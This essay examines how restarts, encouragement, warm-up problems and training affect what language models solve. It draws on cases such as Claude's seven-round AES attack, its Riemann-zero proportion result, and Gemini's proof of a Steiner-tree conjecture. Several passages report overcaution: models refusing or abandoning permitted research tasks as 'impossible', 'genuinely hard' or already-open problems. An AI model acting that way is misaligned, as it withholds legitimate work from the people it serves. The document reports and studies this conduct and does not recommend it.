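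In this case, Stappers restarted Claude only because it sometimes stopped on random errors, and he lost some of the earlier results when he did. He also had to remind it repeatedly to update the file of results. Later he asked Claude to continue with even m, and it got stuck. Eventually it could no longer write and run its test programs correctly, and he gave up. That seems like a good point to start a fresh session with the file, but Knuth doesn't mention one. GPT-5.4 Pro later settled the even case, but we don't know whether a restarted Claude would have.

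A summary keeps conclusions and drops most of the reasoning behind them. This helps if the reasoning was bad, because the new session can't copy it. But it also makes a mistaken conclusion look as solid as a correct one, so the safest conclusions to carry over are those that are easy to check. Suppose a long attempt at x⁴ − 13x² + 36 = 0 ends with the note "2 and −2 are solutions". A new session can check this in seconds. If the note is "2 and −2 are the only solutions", which is false, the new session would have to solve the equation to find out.

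A person who chooses what goes into the summary may pass on judgement along with facts. If they include only one of ten approaches, for example, they signal that it looks promising. If the model writes the summary in the old session, the misleading text is still in its context. Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to consolidate everything the user has told it and taking only that to a new conversation, which leaves out the model's own conclusions.

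It is unclear whether a model that hasn't been influenced by the failed attempt should choose the next strategy. *Contextual Drag* compared starting from an independent strategy with having the model simply rewrite the wrong draft. The independent strategy gave better results on science questions for all six models tested, but rewriting was better for four of the six on HMMT 2025.

For ordinary conversations, very short summaries seem to be enough. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) took real chats and replaced each of the model's earlier replies with a one-sentence summary, leaving the user's messages unchanged. GPT-5 judged the next reply and often rated the version with summaries as good as or better than the version with the full history. Deleting the whole history made replies much worse. These results may not carry over to long proofs, because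 more than a third of the users' later messages made sense on their own, which is rarely true of the later steps in a proof.

Sessions that start from the same summary also share its mistakes. Ten such sessions are ten draws with the summary as context, so their success rate estimates p(x | s, b), where s is the summary. It doesn't directly measure the cold chance.

### When a restart costs more than it gains

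Restarting hurts when the earlier text was mostly right. In the replays by Li and colleagues, blanking the model's earlier replies lowered scores by 13 points on programming tasks, probably because those replies contained code that was still useful. But it raised scores by 22 points on tasks where the model had to call software functions.

In the ten-step problem with even odds on each step, suppose the model has finished four steps and never notices a mistake in them. The user thinks all four are correct with probability q. Staying then succeeds with probability q/64, because six steps remain, and starting over succeeds with probability 1/1,024. The user should therefore restart only if q is below 1/16, which means the existing steps are less likely to all be correct than four new ones would be. Staying also avoids repeating those steps. If the four steps are right and the trouble began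 later, a fresh session that contains only those steps keeps the progress and removes the rest.

A restart also helps less when something other than the model points out the model's mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined 2,620 long runs by AI agents, in which people had marked the first mistake. Coding agents often failed to notice their mistakes but recovered anyway, because the programming environment gave them detailed feedback. Agents that operated a computer through its screen tended to notice that something was wrong but stay stuck. A restart probably helps these screen-operating agents more, provided it doesn't throw away correct work.

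## Can encouragement change what a model solves?

Fresh sessions don't help if the model declines the problem in every one. Sometimes a model replies that a task is impossible, stops early, or does something easier instead. A message such as "keep going" may then be enough to get a serious attempt, and Anthropic partly credits such messages for two research results in 2026.

For such problems, the chance of success has two parts:

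chance of success = (chance of a serious attempt) × (chance that a serious attempt succeeds)

Suppose a model makes a serious attempt at a problem 5% of the time, and 30% of its serious attempts succeed. It then solves the problem 1.5% of the time. If encouragement raises the share of serious attempts to 90%, the solve rate rises to 27%. If encouragement only makes serious attempts more frequent, it can't raise the solve rate above 30%, and it doesn't help with a problem where serious attempts always fail.

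### Tasks that models declined

Until recently, models would not finish even simple tasks. In the blog post *AI models need moral support to make discoveries*, Goedecke (2026) recalls that older models asked to count from zero to one hundred would count to ten and then skip to 99 and 100. Early coding agents asked to review every file in a project would check a few and stop.

Goedecke explains a well-known negative result in the same way. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Apple's 2025 paper *The Illusion of Thinking* argued that reasoning models could not reliably solve it with more than eight disks. Goedecke replies that the models were unwilling to try. DeepSeek-R1 worked out that ten disks take 1,023 moves and then called writing them all out "impossible".

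DeepSeek-R1 might still have failed even if it had tried. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time completes all 1,023 moves in 36% of attempts, but at 99% per move it does so about once in 30,000. Goedecke gave the eight-disk puzzle to a small Qwen model that someone had altered to remove its tendency to refuse requests. It started readily but failed about halfway through. He also concedes that a model may decline a long task because of a real limit on the length of its output.

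### Claude and a weakened cipher

The first of the two research results concerns AES, the most widely used block cipher. AES-128 encrypts data in ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to learn how secure the full cipher is. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a researcher built a scaffold that let Claude Mythos Preview propose and test ideas, and asked the model to improve on the best published attacks.

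Claude would not engage with the problem at first. Its early runs ended with messages that five and six rounds were "just genuinely hard" and that there was "nothing easy to find". The researcher answered with five messages, which Anthropic published with their spelling mistakes:

| When | Part of the message | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| After the first runs | Models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try" | Led Claude to rewrite its scaffold |
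| Next | "the whole point is to find something better than existing approaches" | Moved the target to seven rounds |
| A few hours later | "we want to find new attacks" | Ruled out simple attacks |
| The next morning | "we don't want to change the targets" | Ruled out switching to another cipher |
| That night | "we are not looking for low hanging fruit, we want proper research" | Ruled out easy results |

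The main idea came three days later. After a few more days and a total of one billion output tokens, Claude had an attack on seven-round AES that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The attack is still far too slow to use, and it doesn't break full AES. The work cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices. Claude's work took about a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month gaining confidence that the method was correct.

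The last message, which Anthropic describes as encouragement, contains no praise. The only praise is in the third message, which mentions a "highly inteligent" model. The researcher was mostly telling Claude what would count as a result. Claude was probably right that there was nothing easy to find, since the eventual attack took a billion tokens, but it should not have stopped there.

Claude also responded to the first message by rewriting the scaffold's instructions so that the model would look for genuinely novel ideas, and it then found some for six rounds. The later runs therefore differed from the early ones in their instructions as well as in the researcher's messages.

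The same post describes the model overcoming a premature judgment that an approach was impossible, without a person's help. Several Mythos agents were working in parallel to find weaknesses in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Two of them investigated the idea that eventually worked. One rejected it as infeasible, the other found a way to use it, and after exchanging messages they agreed that the attack was effective. Working with a second copy of itself may sometimes help a model as much as encouragement from a user.

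### Claude and the zeta function

The second result came from an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, three months before Alpöge and Claude proved it. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function that matter for the prime numbers lie on one line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked.

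Sumner asked it to try again. In a second session, Claude coordinated about 60 subagents, copies of the model with their own contexts. It proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, though it did not prove the hypothesis itself. The previous best was 41.6%. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens. According to Anthropic, Sumner mostly sent variants of "keep going" or "believe in yourself", which seem to have helped Claude overcome some initial scepticism. Anthropic also says that a prompt with similar encouragement helped Claude disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra.

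One exchange suggests that the encouragement did not work quite that way. Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'* reports that Sumner began the second session by telling Claude to take "a big leap of faith" in its capabilities, and Claude replied, "That's not a confidence problem I can fix by believing harder."

Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, an account that Claude wrote from the logs, gives the context for this reply. The coordinator, the copy of Claude that ran the session, had just read its notes on 106 ideas left over from the first session and concluded that each was a known theorem, a restatement of the hypothesis, a numerical check or close to a tautology. Its reply meant that none of them was a partial proof, which more confidence would not change, though out of context it looks like a refusal to try. The coordinator's assessment seems to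 have been right, because nothing in the final arguments came from those notes.

Sumner told it to go ahead anyway, and within half an hour the coordinator had started on 13 approaches, none of which worked. He then asked what steps would bring a proof closer, received a list of six, and told Claude to attempt them all. About 21 hours into the session, when almost everything had failed, he asked for "more ideas and directions". One of the subagents launched in response returned three and a half hours later with an argument that at least half of the zeros lie on the line. Sumner later wrote "Push it to 2/3", and another subagent found a way. A refinement raised the proportion to 67.2%.

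Live Science reports that the team turned to a more modest goal after hitting a wall. Claude's account suggests that the change came later and was less deliberate than the article implies. The coordinator kept working on the full hypothesis for most of a day. It first mentioned a result about the proportion of zeros as a valuable possible outcome in its instructions to the subagent that found the one-half argument. Sumner made the proportion an explicit goal only after that argument existed. The figure of two thirds may also have come from Claude, since the coordinator had guessed it when Sumner asked it to predict his next request.

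The human messages therefore had nearly opposite effects in the two cases. The researcher working on AES kept Claude from settling for an easier problem, while Sumner got his result from one.

Sumner's encouragement also never reached the subagents directly. Each one saw only its written instructions and assigned files, so his messages could affect only what the coordinator launched and the instructions it wrote. Of the 58 subagents that ran, two found the main ideas, while about 30 worked on the hypothesis and produced nothing the proof used. This result looks a lot like the benefit of making more attempts.

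He also supplied a little mathematics. Three of the 13 early approaches grew out of his suggestions, but all three failed, so they can't explain the success.

Claude's scepticism was also useful. When the first subagent returned its argument, the coordinator told Sumner "my prior is that it's wrong" and sent the proof to three more subagents to find the error. They found a real gap, and one of them proposed the repair that the final proof uses. A model more confident in its own work might have skipped this check.

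Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found*, an annotated transcript, confirms the request for more directions and the coordinator's doubts about the proof. But the published records leave out Claude's private reasoning, so they can't show whether encouragement changed how it approached the mathematics.

### What an encouraging message can do

A message like "keep going" could help in several ways, of which only the first has much to do with morale. It could lead the model to try harder where it would otherwise give a perfunctory answer. It could rule out an easier problem that the model might solve instead, as most of the messages about AES did. It could restart a model that had stopped, which adds running time. It could also contain information about the solution.

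How much information an encouraging message gives a model depends on what the sender knows. When GPT-5 Pro wrongly answered that the black-hole equation had no interesting symmetries, a reply of "keep looking" from Lupsasca would have been a hint, because he had already found three symmetries. The same words from the Anthropic researcher could not reveal that a better attack on seven rounds of AES existed, because nobody knew whether one did. The choice of seven rounds could still have conveyed some judgement about where to look, though the researchers were not experts in cryptography.

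Even a user who doesn't know the answer can give the model information by accident. If they write "try again" only after spotting a mistake, the message signals that the answer was wrong. An evaluator can avoid this by sending the same message after every answer, right or wrong.

An experiment could separate the other effects by running the same model many times on the same problem, with the same scaffold and token budget, and sending messages at the same points in each run. One group of runs would receive only an automatic "continue", a second would receive praise without instructions, and a third would receive rules such as "don't switch to another cipher". If the first group did as well as the others, running time would explain the gain. If the rules helped and the praise did not, the original request was probably unclear about what counted as success.

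Anthropic reports no such comparison for either result, and nobody seems to have published one for a research problem. Cost is one likely reason. An experiment needs about 60 runs in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 30%, which would cost about $12 million at $100,000 a run.

### Cheaper tests

A test on easier problems would cost far less, and the team that worked with AlphaEvolve was in a good position to run one. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and an automatic scorer picks the best ones. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician who worked with it on 67 problems, said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* that positive reinforcement such as "You can do this" seemed to help, but added, "We don't know why."

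In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested what affects the system's performance. On a problem about an inequality, they varied the number of parallel processes, with up to 100 experiments per setting, and compared a cheap language model with an expensive one. Running the cheap model enough times to beat the best published bound cost only a few dollars. They don't report comparing prompts with and without encouragement, though the same setup would have allowed it.

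One of their findings suggests a possible explanation. Runs that used only the strongest models sometimes did worse than runs that also used weaker ones, perhaps because the weaker models added variety. Since AlphaEvolve keeps the best programs and discards the rest, a prompt that made the model's suggestions bolder could help even if most of them got worse. This benefit would depend on selection, so it might disappear in an ordinary chat, where the user sees only one answer.

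Another approach is steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity while it runs. The pattern usually distinguishes two kinds of behaviour. Goedecke recommends a blog post that he says extracted and strengthened a "motivation" pattern in Qwen-3.5-27B, but he gives no figures on whether the model then solved more problems.

The clearest result on something similar comes from *Qwen3.5-4B Capability Vector v1* (AlexWortega, 2026). Adding a "capability" pattern to a smaller model did not significantly raise its success rate in about 80 runs on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of work at a computer's command line. The experiment did not test motivation and could have missed a small effect. But it shows that a plausible-sounding pattern inside a model need not improve the model's results, which is a reason to ask for solved problems as evidence.

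### Hiding that a problem is open

A user can remove whatever discourages the model instead of encouraging it. Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026) report in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* that Google's Gemini sometimes refused to attempt a problem because it recognised the statement as an open conjecture from a paper in its context. Their remedy, "context de-identification", is to remove the paper and give the model only the problem and the definitions it needs.

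The main example is a conjecture about Steiner trees. A Steiner tree is the shortest network that connects a set of points, and it may pass through extra points. In the conjecture, the points come from a graph, which is a set of dots with lines between some of them. A fixed rule turns each line into a point in a high-dimensional space. The conjecture is that, among all graphs with the same number of lines, the shortest Steiner tree comes from the star, the graph in which every line meets at one central dot.

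Karthik C. S., a computer scientist at Rutgers University, first had an internal Google model try the conjecture with the paper in its context. It suggested using the Kirszbraun extension theorem, then dropped the idea because it would not give an elementary proof, though nobody had asked for one. When Karthik gave the same prompt to Gemini Ultra, it repeatedly declined because the problem was open. He then removed the paper, and Gemini Ultra began to work on the problem.

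The finished proof is short. Under the rule, two lines become points √2 apart if they share a dot and 2 apart if they don't. In a star all the lines share a dot, so all the distances are √2. Moving any other graph's points to the star's points therefore never increases a distance. By Kirszbraun's theorem, this move can be extended to the whole space, again without increasing any distance. Applying the extended move to the other graph's shortest tree gives a network for the star that is no longer than that tree.

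The proof is so short that unwillingness was plausibly a large part of the obstacle. Removing the paper got Gemini Ultra to try, but its first argument was vague. Karthik pointed out which parts needed a proper proof, then showed it a summary of the internal model's output, including why that model had given up on its approach. Gemini Ultra completed the proof with Kirszbraun's theorem only after seeing this summary, which supplied the main tool.

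Models sometimes attempt a problem even when the context identifies it as open. In another case, the same researchers gave a Gemini model a paper on assigning items to buyers as the items arrive, and asked it to find an open question in the paper and solve it. In a single reply, the model chose a conjecture and disproved it with an example of three items and two buyers. Here, though, the request made clear that the task was to solve an open problem.

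De-identification can remove a paper's useful results along with its discouraging labels. Woodruff and colleagues found that adding relevant papers greatly improved proofs in specialised fields. A user could instead keep the definitions and lemmas and delete only the remarks that call the target a conjecture. This would hardly help with a problem as famous as the Riemann hypothesis, which a model would recognise in almost any wording.

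### Is self-belief the obstacle?

Goedecke thinks that models' pessimistic beliefs about their own abilities are one of the main things holding back AI discoveries, though he doesn't mean beliefs in the human sense. In his view, models give up too early because they became able to solve long-standing problems before their training data contained examples of models doing so. He advises users to persist, refuse easier substitutes and reassure the model that it is more capable than it believes.

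The refusals suggest that something like this happens. Gemini Ultra declined a problem when the paper was in its context but worked on it once the paper was removed, although the mathematics was the same. But Woodruff and colleagues suggest a simpler cause for the internal model's caution. Their prompts asked for rigour, and instructions meant to prevent invented proofs may also lead a model to abandon a promising approach. If so, the remedy is a better instruction, and reassurance may be unnecessary.

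The two Anthropic results also have simpler explanations. Claude worked for days after the first encouraging messages and used a great deal of computation. It also received a clearer statement of the goal in the AES work and made dozens of separate attempts in the zeta work. An automatic "continue" message and a good set of rules might have produced either result. The published cases are mostly successes, and users rarely write about encouragement that didn't help, so we don't know how often it fails.

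In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved the unit-distance problem, a famous question by Paul Erdős about points in the plane. Mitra (2026), in *LLMs and Napkin Problems*, describes OpenAI's prompt as hardly more complex than "Solve this problem please". Mitra had ChatGPT write a prompt in the same style for two lesser-known open problems about wireless networks. GPT-5.5 apparently tried both but solved neither. This is weak evidence about the prompt style because the test covered only two problems and used a different model.

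Goedecke expects the obstacle to disappear as AI discoveries enter the training data and models come across reports of them online. He even predicts that discoveries would speed up if capabilities stopped improving. If he is right, encouragement should make less difference to newer models. The internal OpenAI model that attempted about 4,000 problems by October 2026 got only one prompt for most of them, so it got no follow-up encouragement on those. That fits his prediction, but it also fits the possibility that follow-up encouragement never mattered much.

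## How can one tell a drawn-out ability from supplied help?

A message like "keep going" usually contains nothing about the solution. At the other extreme, a user can paste the whole solution into the context and ask for it back, and almost any model will give the right answer. So if we allow every possible context, nearly every model "can solve" nearly everything. This includes open problems, because a context could contain a proof that nobody has written yet.

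A stricter definition could depend on what the model does with the context, on what the helper knew, or on how hard it would be to find the same help without that knowledge.

### Solving and copying

Harding and Sharadin say a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". They count an output as a try if the best explanation for it is that it was directed at the task. An evaluator can check this by changing the input. The answer to a sum should change when the numbers change but stay the same when the question is reworded. A model told to output 57 whatever the question still outputs 57 when 23 + 34 becomes 24 + 34, so its correct answer to the first sum doesn't count as a try.

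The same check works for a warm-up. Suppose the context contains the solved equation y² − 13y + 36 = 0, and the evaluator changes the target from x⁴ − 13x² + 36 = 0 to x⁴ − 10x² + 9 = 0. The correct answers are now 1, −1, 3 and −3. A model that was only taking square roots of the warm-up's answers would still output 2, −2, 3 and −3.

By this definition, encouragement that only makes serious attempts more frequent can't create a capability.

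But the check doesn't exclude hints. A model told to "treat x² as the unknown" still has to do the algebra, so its answer changes with the equation as it should, even though the hint supplied the only real idea in the solution. The account is also hard to apply to a single research problem, because it requires reliable success across many problems of the same kind, and an open problem rarely has many variants with known answers.

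*LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes extra computation, which makes better use of what a system already has, from new evidence or tools, which change what any amount of computation could achieve. For example, if two patients have identical records and only one is ill, no amount of reasoning about the records will get more than half of such cases right on average, but a blood test could. The distinction is useful for questions of fact but not for mathematics, where the problem statement already determines the answer. A mathematical hint only saves the work of finding an idea, so it should be judged by how much work it saves and whether someone without the answer could have given it.

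### What the helper knows

People who know an answer can give it away without meaning to. The best-known case is Hans, a horse exhibited in the early 1900s by a German schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten. Hans seemed to do arithmetic, read, and recognise musical notes, and he gave most answers by tapping a hoof. A commission of 13 people, including a circus manager and a zoo director, found no trickery.

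The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then compared questions whose answers the questioner knew with questions whose answers nobody present knew. These are some of the results that Pfungst, in *Clever Hans*, reports:

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when nobody knew |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
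| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

In one test, Pfungst asked Hans to spell three words using a table of letters. Pfungst knew where only two of the letters were, and Hans got only those two right.

Tests with blinders showed that Hans got his answers by watching the questioner. He was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% of the time when he couldn't. Pfungst eventually noticed that questioners involuntarily leaned forward slightly after asking, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads up slightly when the count was right, which stopped it. In a typical series of trials where von Osten didn't know the number, Hans tapped too many times on every card, for instance 14 times for an 8 and 17 times for a 10, as one would expect if nobody gave the signal to stop.

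Hans could reliably notice small movements. His high scores were no evidence that he could do arithmetic, because the questioner supplied the whole answer.

A user who knows the answer can signal it in text, much as Clever Hans's questioners did with head movements. Suppose a question has four possible answers, and the user writes "are you sure?" after every wrong one and "great" after the right one. A program that goes through the options in order will always finish on the right answer. As with Hans, the remedy is to have someone who doesn't know the answer send the messages, or to write them all in advance. The choice of a warm-up problem can also leak information, and a helper who knows the solution can't reliably judge how much that knowledge affected the choice.

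Weak precautions can be worse than none, because they make a bad test look like a good one. In the tests of the horse Clever Hans, the first blinders were too small, and in 39 trials nobody could tell whether he had seen the questioner. He was right in 72% of these. Counting them as trials in which he saw nothing, as his owner von Osten did, makes Hans appear to have been right about half the time without seeing anyone. A mathematician who helps a model without having a proof, but strongly suspects what the proof looks like, is a similarly doubtful case. An experimenter should either exclude such helpers or report their results separately.

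### Help in bits

One can use information theory to measure how much a helper contributes by choosing a warm-up problem. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Choosing one warm-up from N candidates conveys at most log₂ N bits. For 16 candidates the limit is 4 bits, because four yes-or-no answers can identify any one of them.

Suppose that only one of the 16 warm-ups works, and that the model solves the target half of the time after that warm-up and never after the others. A helper who knows which one works needs two sessions on average to get a solution. A helper who picks a warm-up at random for each session needs 32 on average, 16 times as many.

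A similar limit holds whatever the chances of success are. The average chance over the N warm-ups is the sum of their chances divided by N, so the best warm-up is at most N times as good as the average one. Picking warm-ups at random therefore takes at most 2^b times as many tries as a choice worth b bits, as long as someone can recognise a correct solution.

A larger search budget can replace help. Four bits of help take 16 times the budget to replace, ten bits take about 1,000 times, and forty bits take about a trillion times, which is impractical. If an uninformed search could find a useful warm-up within a budget someone would actually use, it's reasonable to say that the model had the ability at that budget. If the search would need an impractical budget, the helper supplied something that the model and its user did not have.

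log₂ N can be too high or too low. It is too high when people without the answer would tend to make the same choice. If half of them would pick a particular warm-up, picking it conveys only about one bit, however long the list is, so it matters whether the warm-up in the black-hole experiment was the obvious one. log₂ N is too low when the list itself contains expert knowledge. Writing 16 problems that include a useful one may be harder than choosing among them, and log₂ N measures only the choice. Having the model write the list avoids this problem.

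Choosing among results also adds information. Someone who runs a model k times and keeps the best run contributes up to log₂ k bits, or 5 bits for 32 runs. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a program that guesses at random is right 25% of the time, but at least one of ten guesses is right 94% of the time. If a proof checker can pick out the correct proof, the model and the checker together can solve the problem without a person who knows the answer. But if the choice requires an answer key, the high score is little guide to what a user without the key would get. The same applies to a researcher who tries ten warm-ups and reports only the one that worked.

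A short message can help a great deal with a single problem, because bits measure the amount of information, not how useful it is. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question completely. For the equation in x⁴, the four solutions take less space to write down than an explanation of the substitution.

This difficulty mostly disappears for a large set of problems, because a short message can't contain all the answers. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measure help as the length of the shortest program that brings a given model to a given score on a task. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the model's parameters. They found that a program of 1.2 million bits, or 151 kilobytes, could be enough to bring an open model to strong performance on some of their tasks, which included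 mathematics and translation. That is a tiny fraction of the model's size, so most of what the model needed was already in it.

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so this figure is an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also decline to say how short a program must be to count as only bringing out an ability. Their results suggest the difference between bringing out an ability and supplying it is a matter of degree. Models that had only been through initial training could reach strong scores on the tasks tested, but often only with programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. After further training by their developers, the same models reached these scores with programs several orders of magnitude shorter.

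### Estimating success from an expert's choices

In 2024, Phuong and others used bits to estimate how often a model would complete a task unaided when it almost never does. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, describe the method and test it. At each step the model writes several possible continuations, and software sorts them from most to least probable. An expert then picks the first one that seems to make progress. Picking the continuation in position i costs log₂(i(i + 1)) bits, and the estimated chance that the model would have succeeded alone is

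1/(i₁(i₁ + 1)) × 1/(i₂(i₂ + 1)) × …

with one factor for each step. The factors for positions 1, 2 and 3 are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12. If the expert picks the first continuation twice and then the third, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12 = 1/48, or about 2%.

Højmark's team chose ten tasks that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 could complete at least occasionally, so that they could compare the estimate with the real success rate over 100 runs. They also tested a second method from the same paper, which divides a task into milestones. The model starts at each milestone with the earlier ones already completed, and the evaluator multiplies the success rates together. These are five of the ten tasks:

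| Task | Real success rate | Estimate from expert's choices | Estimate from milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 0.4% | 95% |
| Analyse a file of food sales | 95% | 5.5% | 77% |
| Calculate a volume of freon | 91% | 0.2% | 56% |
| Follow puzzles through folders | 79% | 0.4% | 39% |
| Modify a program twice | 3% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

The estimates from expert choices were too low on every task and had little relation to the real rates. The main reason is that every step adds at least one bit, even if any continuation would have worked. The doubling task has eight milestones, and picking the first continuation at each gives 1/256, or 0.4%, the estimate in the table. Højmark and colleagues also show that no better conversion from bits to success rates could fix this. Trivial steps, such as printing "hello world", can be added to an easy task until it has as many bits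 as a hard one, although the model still nearly always completes it.

A fairer measure of the help given at a step would depend on the share of continuations that make progress. If 15 out of 16 do, picking one of them supplies log₂(16/15), or 0.09 bits. This measure fits the statistical theory that Højmark's team used to analyse the method, but the expert would have to judge all 16 continuations at every step. It would also still underestimate the model's unaided success rate when the model can recover from a bad step. For warm-ups too, log₂ N is an upper limit on the help, and the real amount may be far lower.

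The milestone estimates were better but still often too low, because a model can reach the right answer without completing every milestone in the prescribed order. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 are long out of date, but both errors come from the methods, so better models would not remove them.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, asked what evaluators can conclude when a model fails every attempt at every milestone. For a task with four milestones and ten failures at each, the results show with 97.5% confidence that the model has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts at single milestones, if each failure sends it back to the beginning. If the model keeps its progress after a failure, this limit holds for only ten attempts.

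Both figures depend on the assumption that nothing in the model's context during real use raises its chance of reaching any milestone above its chance in the test. A useful warm-up does raise that chance, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test does not check the assumption. Even a long record of failures without a warm-up is therefore weak evidence of what a model will do after a good one.

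### An experiment on a warm-up

The most direct way to find out how much a helper contributed is to vary who chooses the warm-up. Suppose an expert who knows the solution seems to have raised a model's chance on a target problem from 10% to 50%. The experimenter would run the expert's warm-up many times alongside four alternatives:

| What comes before the target problem | What a comparison with the expert's warm-up tests |
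|---|---|
| Nothing | Whether the extra work explains the gain |
| An unrelated problem that takes equally long | Whether any solved problem would help as much |
| A warm-up chosen by someone without the answer | Whether the helper had to know the answer |
| A warm-up written by the model | Whether the model needed a helper at all |

Every run should use the same version of the model, a fresh session, no web search and the same total number of tokens, including those spent on the warm-up. If a cold run stops before using all its tokens, the software can start another attempt with the rest, but the experimenter has to decide in advance which answer counts, for example the last one. Counting the run as a success if either answer is right would give cold runs an extra chance that the other groups don't get.

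Pfungst's results suggest further precautions. Several people should choose warm-ups independently, seeing only the target problem, and commit to their choices before any run begins. Every message should come from a fixed script. Whoever marks the answers should not know which group they came from. One could also add a warm-up with a deliberately false result, similar to the false prerequisites in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*.

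The number of runs depends on the size of the effect. For two success rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the usual formula for the number of runs in each group is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 10% and 50%, this is

(1.27 + 0.49)² / 0.16 = 19.4

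so each group needs about 20 runs. A typical result would be 2 successes out of 20 cold and 10 out of 20 after the warm-up. If the warm-up did nothing, a difference at least that large would arise only about 1.4% of the time.

Twenty runs in each group is close to the minimum. The formula is an approximation, and a stricter exact test needs about 25. Comparing the expert's warm-up with all four alternatives makes it more likely that at least one difference will appear by chance, and allowing for that with the same formula raises the number from 20 to 28. Detecting a small effect, such as a rise from 10% to 20%, takes about 200 runs in each group.

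Testing one target problem with five groups of 20 takes 100 runs. If each run takes under half an hour, as in the black-hole experiment, all 100 would take about two days in sequence and much less in parallel. This is practical for most problems that a model can solve in a single session.

Those runs would reveal a lot about one problem but little about warm-ups in general, so the experiment needs several targets. With ten targets, the warm-up group would come out ahead on nine or more only about 1% of the time if warm-ups had no effect. The best targets are problems that the model solves occasionally, which *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* describes as the frontier of a model's learning. The experimenter has to select them with one set of cold runs and then measure the cold success rate again with new runs. Otherwise, some problems will qualify only because the model was unlucky in the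 first set, and its success rate on them will seem to improve whatever comes before them.

If the model succeeds half the time after the expert's warm-up and about as often after one it wrote itself, the gain didn't depend on the expert, and it is reasonable to say that the warm-up drew out an ability. If only the expert's warm-up works and all the other groups stay near 10%, the expert probably supplied part of the solution. In an intermediate case, helpers who don't know the answer would find a good warm-up some of the time. Their success rate would show how much of the gain is available without knowing the answer. Most users would care about this rate, since they rarely know the answer to a problem they give a model.

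### Practice that changes the model

AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind, and LADDER, a training method tested on integrals, can generate easier variants of a target problem and train a model on them. This resembles a series of warm-ups, but it changes the model's parameters. The effect therefore remains in a fresh session, and the model that solves the target is, strictly speaking, no longer the one that first failed it.

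Researchers disagree about whether such a success still reveals an ability of the original model. One argument that it does is that nobody gives the system a solution. A model writes the variants, an automatic checker marks the attempts, and the original model could evidently make use of the practice. Harding and Sharadin regard the trained model as a different one, but they accept that success after very little training is indirect evidence that the original already had the ability.

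*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) summarises work by Yue and others on models trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models did better than the originals when each had one attempt at a problem, but the originals did equally well or better when given many attempts. This suggests the training mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions that the originals could already produce occasionally.

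Sun's team got a very different result with puzzles based on Manufactoria, a game about building machines that sort robots. They invented a new programming language for the puzzles, so the model can't have seen solutions in its training data. A small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts. After training on 742 other puzzles of the same kind, it solved all 100.

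The training did not use easier puzzles. It first rewarded programs for each test case they passed, because pass-or-fail training had nothing to reward. It then rewarded only fully correct programs. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded, and then the success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

The original model may have had some chance of solving these puzzles, even though it failed all 128 attempts at each. Over 100 puzzles that makes 12,800 failures, which is compatible with an average success rate of up to about 1 in 4,000. But the training involved so much feedback that it seems more natural to say it taught the model something than that it drew out an ability, even though nobody showed the model a solution. Each step used 768 attempts, so those 450 steps alone involved about 346,000 marked attempts. When fewer than 1% of attempts succeed, a pass-or-fail mark conveys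 at most about 0.08 bits, which still adds up to as much as 28,000 bits, compared with four bits for a choice among 16 warm-ups.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model learns from training. Before the model trains on each example, they count the bits needed to convey the correct answer, given the model's current predictions. A confident correct prediction takes almost no bits, and an even guess between two answers takes one. They add up these counts and subtract the bits needed for the same number of new examples after training. The difference measures how much training improved the model's ability to predict.

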